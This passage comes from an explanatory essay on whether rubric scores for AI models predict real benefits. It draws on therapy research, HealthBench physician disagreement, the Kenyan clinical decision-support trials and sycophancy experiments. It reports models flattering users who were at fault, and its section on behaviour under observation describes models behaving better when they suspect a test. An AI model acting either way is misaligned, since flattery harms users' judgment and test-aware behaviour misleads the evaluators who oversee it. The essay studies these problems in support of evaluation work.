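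Quicker measures would have conflicted. Students in the two groups completed almost exactly the same number of problems, so a developer who tracked completion would have concluded that the algorithm had no effect. But a model judge rated the adaptive group's chats as more productive. These students also spent more time and made more attempts, which Chung and colleagues think explains nearly all of the gain. That explanation is less certain than the gain, because the researchers didn't randomize effort.

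The trial is good evidence that adapting the order of problems helps, but it doesn't validate any rubric for the chatbot's replies, since both groups used the same chatbot. The benefit also seems to have depended on experience, as beginners gained 0.22 SD while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. A simulated student that performs equally well whatever ability level it is asked to play would probably have missed this difference.

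## Rubric scores for sycophancy, empathy and other dispositions

Psychotherapy researchers also use trained raters to score therapists from recordings, then compare the scores with how the clients fared. A therapy session resembles a tutoring conversation more than a classroom lesson does, because it usually involves one therapist and one client.

### Therapists' skill and patients' recovery

Raters usually score adherence, which is how far the therapist used the methods that the treatment prescribes, and competence, which is how skillfully the therapist used them. For example, a cognitive therapist gets credit for adherence by helping a patient question a gloomy thought, and for competence by doing it at the right moment without starting an argument.

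*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) combined 36 studies and concluded that adherence and competence may play little role in whether symptoms improve, though results varied a lot between studies. The correlations with outcome were 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, neither significant. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) updated this work with 62 studies, and separated those that took account of which therapist treated each patient from those that didn't.

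| Score | Correlation with outcome, therapist ignored (95% interval) | Correlation with outcome, therapist taken into account (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.16) | 0.04 (−0.18 to 0.25) |
| Competence | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.21) |
| Integrity, which combines the two | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.23) | 0.23 (0.01 to 0.43) |

The 0.17 for competence is about as large as the MET project's correlations between observation scores and math gains in another class.

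The 0.03 looks much worse, but it comes from only seven studies with 517 patients, and its interval includes 0.17. It also takes account of the therapist. A warm therapist may get high competence scores and good results even if the rated techniques contribute nothing, and the adjustment removes some of this effect. That is sensible for a researcher who wants to know whether the techniques work, but a patient choosing between therapists would want to leave the effect in, and so would a company choosing between AI models. The integrity results are encouraging, but they come from only seven samples, and the studies defined integrity in different ways.

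The true link could be stronger than 0.17, because many of the studies were clinical trials. Trials train and supervise therapists to work in much the same way, and less variation among therapists lowers the correlation. The link could also be weaker, because when a study had several ratings, Power and colleagues used the one closest to the end of treatment. By then, a patient's recovery may be raising the therapist's rating.

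Competence seems to matter more in some treatments than in others. Power and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of seven studies of cognitive behavioral therapy that found correlations between competence and outcome of 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression. In their own data, the correlation was negative for addiction treatment. In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues (2012) had five trained raters score two sessions per patient on a scale written for that one treatment. Competence significantly predicted improvement as judged by separate assessors. A specific rubric may work better than a general one, though this is only one trial.

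Researchers have found a stronger link between outcome and the alliance, meaning the working relationship between therapist and patient. Fluckiger, Wampold and Horvath (2018) combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278. Patients often rate the alliance themselves, so part of the link may exist because people who already feel better rate their therapist more highly. Still, the result resembles the MET project's finding that a student survey predicted math gains better than trained observers did.

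Patients also affect how skillful a therapist looks, and *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* notes that raters therefore need several sessions to score competence reliably. It mentions role-plays with standardized patients as a remedy. Similarly, researchers can give every AI tutor the same transcript.

### Which scores need an outcome

Whether a rubric score needs evidence about outcomes depends on why people care about the behavior. Most people object to a model that lies to its users, just as they object to a tutor that invents a source, even if a particular lie does no harm. A developer can therefore report how often a model lies without running a trial of what happens to users, but still needs a clear definition of lying, consistent raters and realistic conversations.

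Health advice is different, because its main purpose is to make people healthier. Physicians' agreement that an answer is good means little if the answer doesn't help patients.

Empathy can be valued for its own sake or as a means to another outcome. If patients value kind words for their own sake, their ratings of kindness are fairly direct evidence. A hospital that expects a kinder chatbot to make patients take their medicine has to check whether they take it. In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues had health professionals rate answers to 195 patient questions from a public forum. The raters considered 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 5 percent of physicians' answers. But ChatGPT's answers were about four times as long, and the study didn't follow the patients, so it is evidence only of how the answers read. The therapy results on the alliance give some reason to expect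 a benefit from empathy, but an alliance develops between two people over weeks, so those results may not apply to single answers from a chatbot.

### How well physicians agree in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, scores models' answers to health questions against criteria from physicians. OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. Two physicians usually judged each answer on each criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases.

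Agreement was 77.5 percent, and 77 percent of all the judgments were "met". Two physicians who answered at random in that proportion would agree about 65 percent of the time, so kappa is a little under 0.4.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 16 percent of the variation in judgments to the criterion and 2 percent to physicians' general leniency. They treat the remaining 82 percent as noise in the physicians' judgment, but some of it must come from real differences between answers, since answers differ in whether they meet a given criterion. Their figures allow a rough split. If "met" is 1 and "not met" is 0, the variance among physicians judging the same answer is half the rate at which two of them disagree, or about 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18.

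| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Some criteria are easier to meet than others | 16% |
| Some answers meet a given criterion better than others | about 23% |
| Some physicians are more lenient than others | 2% |
| Physicians disagree about particular answers | about 59% |

A single physician's verdict on one criterion for one answer therefore has a reliability of about 0.39, close to the 0.37 for a single classroom observation on FFT. A model's total score averages many of these verdicts, so most of the disagreement between physicians should cancel out, but any preference that most of them share would remain.

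The odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when a question was ambiguous or left out information. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. If a question doesn't give a patient's age, physicians may each assume a different one. Filling in such details could improve agreement somewhat, although missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation. It would also make the benchmark less realistic, because real patients leave things out.

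Borgohain and Mariathas also cite HealthBench's own check of its model judge, GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians ranged from 55 to 75 percent, the same range as physicians' agreement with each other. It could reasonably stand in for one physician as a judge, but neither figure is evidence about patients.

### Better-rated care in Nairobi

Two studies at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, compared expert ratings with patient outcomes. They tested AI Consult rather than HealthBench scores. AI Consult uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and an internship.

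*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit came from rated a random sample of 5,666 records. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 38 percent of patients had follow-up data.

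The tool's measured benefit was larger when models judged the records than when physicians did. In GPT-4.1's ratings, records made with the tool had 19 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 22 percent fewer treatment errors. The tool ran on GPT-4o, from the same company, so GPT-4.1 may have been biased toward records that followed a similar model's advice.

In a later trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the result was more common with the tool.

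| Result | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Experts considered the diagnosis appropriate | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Experts considered the treatment plan appropriate | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Experts considered the notes comprehensive | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Antibiotics used correctly | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Patient highly satisfied | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

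The experts clearly preferred the records from visits with the tool, but the trial found no significant difference in treatment failure. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool (2.2 percent) than without it (2.0 percent), while the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 was an estimate of lower odds of failure with the tool. The odds ratio adjusts for clinic and clinician, and the two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it.

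The ratings may still have been right. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so the tool would have had to prevent more than a third of failures for a trial of this size to detect the effect reliably. If failures fell by 13 percent, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, detecting the change would take more than 40,000 patients in each group. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that outcomes that a model affects directly are easier to attribute to it than outcomes like mortality, which matter more but depend on many other things.

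There are two other good explanations for the gap. One is that clinicians may have improved their notes more than their care, since the tool comments on records and the experts were reading records. In the earlier study, the largest improvement was in recorded history-taking, where errors fell by 32 percent. Chilean teachers may similarly have improved their portfolios more than their teaching.

Experts considered 92 percent of a sample of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only about 20 percent and partly followed 57 percent. Good advice can't help much if people don't act on it, as with the students who stopped reading Khanmigo's questions.

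The ratings support the title of NIHR Birmingham BRC's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Showing that the tool made patients healthier would require a larger trial.

### Sycophancy and the user's next decision

Sycophancy is a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models are sycophantic and how this affects people.

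Cheng and colleagues defined sycophancy narrowly enough to score it consistently. A model judge decided whether a reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Across 11 models, replies did this 49 percent more often than people's replies did. Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the poster behaved badly. The models endorsed the poster's behavior in 51 percent of them. The community's verdict isn't always right, but it would have to be wrong very often to explain a figure this high.

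Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effects of sycophancy. In two of them, participants imagined a conflict in which the Reddit community had blamed the person in their position, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that Cheng and colleagues had set up to be sycophantic or not. The table shows the effects in these live conversations, on scales from 1 to 7.

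| Participant's answer | Difference with the sycophantic model |
|---|---|
| How much I was in the right | +1.03 |
| How willing I am to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| How likely I am to use this model again | +0.61 |

Participants rated the sycophantic model higher in quality, even though it made them less willing to repair the relationship. A developer choosing between these two models by user ratings would therefore pick the sycophantic one. Asking users about honesty might not help either, because participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

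Cheng and colleagues also analyzed what participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who received sycophantic replies, 50 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others. Writing a message is closer to real conduct than giving a rating, although nobody checked whether participants treated the other person differently afterward.

Participants also rated a reply's quality 0.64 points higher when they believed a person had written it than when they believed an AI had, but the reply influenced their judgment of the conflict about equally in both cases. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on that judgment compared with a neutral, machine-like one. A rubric that penalized gushing language could therefore miss the endorsement, which was the harmful part.

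These experiments compared endorsement with criticism, without a neutral group, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. (Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as mild approval.) Being more apologetic is probably good in the imagined conflicts, where the community had blamed the participant. The real conflicts had no such verdict, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. The experiments therefore show that sycophancy changes what people think and intend, but they are weaker evidence that it made each person's judgment worse.

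### Changing the rubric, the wording or the judge

Rerunning a model judge with the same instructions doesn't show how much its scores depend on those instructions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites tests in which rewording a criterion changed judges' verdicts, and others in which scores shifted with the order of the criteria or the labels on the score levels.

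Chen and colleagues separate these problems with the scoring form from problems with the judge, such as a bias toward its own writing. Changing only one leaves the other's problems in place, so a reliability study needs to vary both the form and the judge, as Kishore's simulated example did.

Judges can disagree even about what kind of criterion they are reading. Borgohain and Mariathas asked three models from different companies whether HealthBench's criteria were factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgment). Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled 91 percent of them normative, GPT-5.2 76 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 71 percent. The three agreed 80 percent of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.43.

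Many developers now have a language model write the rubric as well. Chen and colleagues cite a study of 1,147 difficult comparisons in which judges were 27 percent more accurate on average with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. The model-written rubrics tended to emphasize format and length and to miss unstated requirements, such as that a plan be feasible. In another test, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the better answer from 55.6 percent without a rubric to 42.9 percent.

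Even a good rubric may rank answers less accurately than comparing them in pairs. On a set of legal tasks, rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the order of quality, while pairwise comparisons reached 0.91. This fits Anand's results on chat benchmarks. But comparing two models can't show how often either one lies.

Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that for any fixed list of criteria, there is some goal with which the rubric's total score has no correlation. The proof matters less in practice if nobody has that goal, which may be the case, but it is another reason to validate a rubric separately for each use.

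### Behavior under observation

Recent frontier models often write that they suspect they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will reflect its behavior in tests and may be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use.

Teachers can also prepare for an announced observation. Psychologists distinguish between maximum performance, which is what people can do when they try, and typical performance, which is what they usually do. The observation is a reasonable test of whether a teacher can lead a good discussion, because a teacher who can't is unlikely to manage it just because the principal is watching. It is a poor test of whether the teacher shouts at students, since almost anyone can avoid shouting for 45 minutes. Similarly, a model that correctly diagnoses a student's mistake in a test has shown that it can, but a model that never flatters anyone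 in a test may still flatter students in ordinary use.

In Hillsborough, teachers who chose their own lessons got higher scores, but their ranking stayed the same. Models may not be so convenient, because some may recognize tests more often than others. Suppose that model A flatters users in 20 percent of ordinary conversations and model B in 30 percent, and that both cut this to 5 percent whenever they suspect a test. If A suspects 10 percent of tests and B suspects 60 percent, their measured rates will be

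A: 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.5%

B: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%.

Model B now looks better, although it flatters more in ordinary use. Thousands more conversations of the same kind would make the scores more precise, but the ranking would still be wrong.

The size of this effect is hard to know for any real model, because a model's output may mention a possible test when its behavior hasn't changed, or fail to mention one when it has. Developers can get some idea by running the same conversations with and without obvious signs of a test, such as an implausibly neat dilemma. A better check is to apply the same rubric to a sample of real conversations, with users' permission, and see whether the rates match.

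### Which predictions carry over

A few conversations are probably a weak basis for a score here too. A physician's judgment of one answer was about as unreliable as a single classroom observation, and therapy researchers also need several sessions for a reliable score. Whether models keep their ranking from one set of situations to another remains untested. Cheng and colleagues found high average rates of endorsement in three very different sets of questions, but a different model could have had the highest rate in each set.

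Some evidence supports the prediction that raters agree less about judgment calls than about surface features. Physicians using HealthBench disagreed more often on criteria that three models had labeled normative. They disagreed in 30 percent of cases about whether an answer sought missing information properly, and in 19 percent about whether it expressed the right amount of uncertainty. But the label explained little of the disagreement, and the models didn't agree well on how to apply it.

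There is little evidence on whether separate rubric scores reflect one general impression, and some of it suggests they don't. Chen and colleagues describe a study that compared rubric scores with business conversion rates (how often a conversation led to the result the company wanted). Some criteria correlated strongly with conversions and others hardly at all, which would be surprising if every score reflected the same impression. Including the weakly correlated criteria made the total score a worse predictor of conversions.

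Outside education, ratings and benefits can differ. Therapists' competence scores only weakly predict recovery, and users preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologize. But none of these studies ranked AI models both by rubric score and by how much they helped people, so the prediction that the two rankings differ is untested here, as it is for AI tutors.

The prediction about training is also untested. Cheng and colleagues warn that training models on user satisfaction may already have made them more sycophantic, but they didn't train a model to test this. A developer could train one model to score well on a sycophancy rubric, leave another as it was, and repeat the live conversations with both. If the rubric still measured what matters after training, people who were at fault should admit it in their letters more often if they talked to the trained model.
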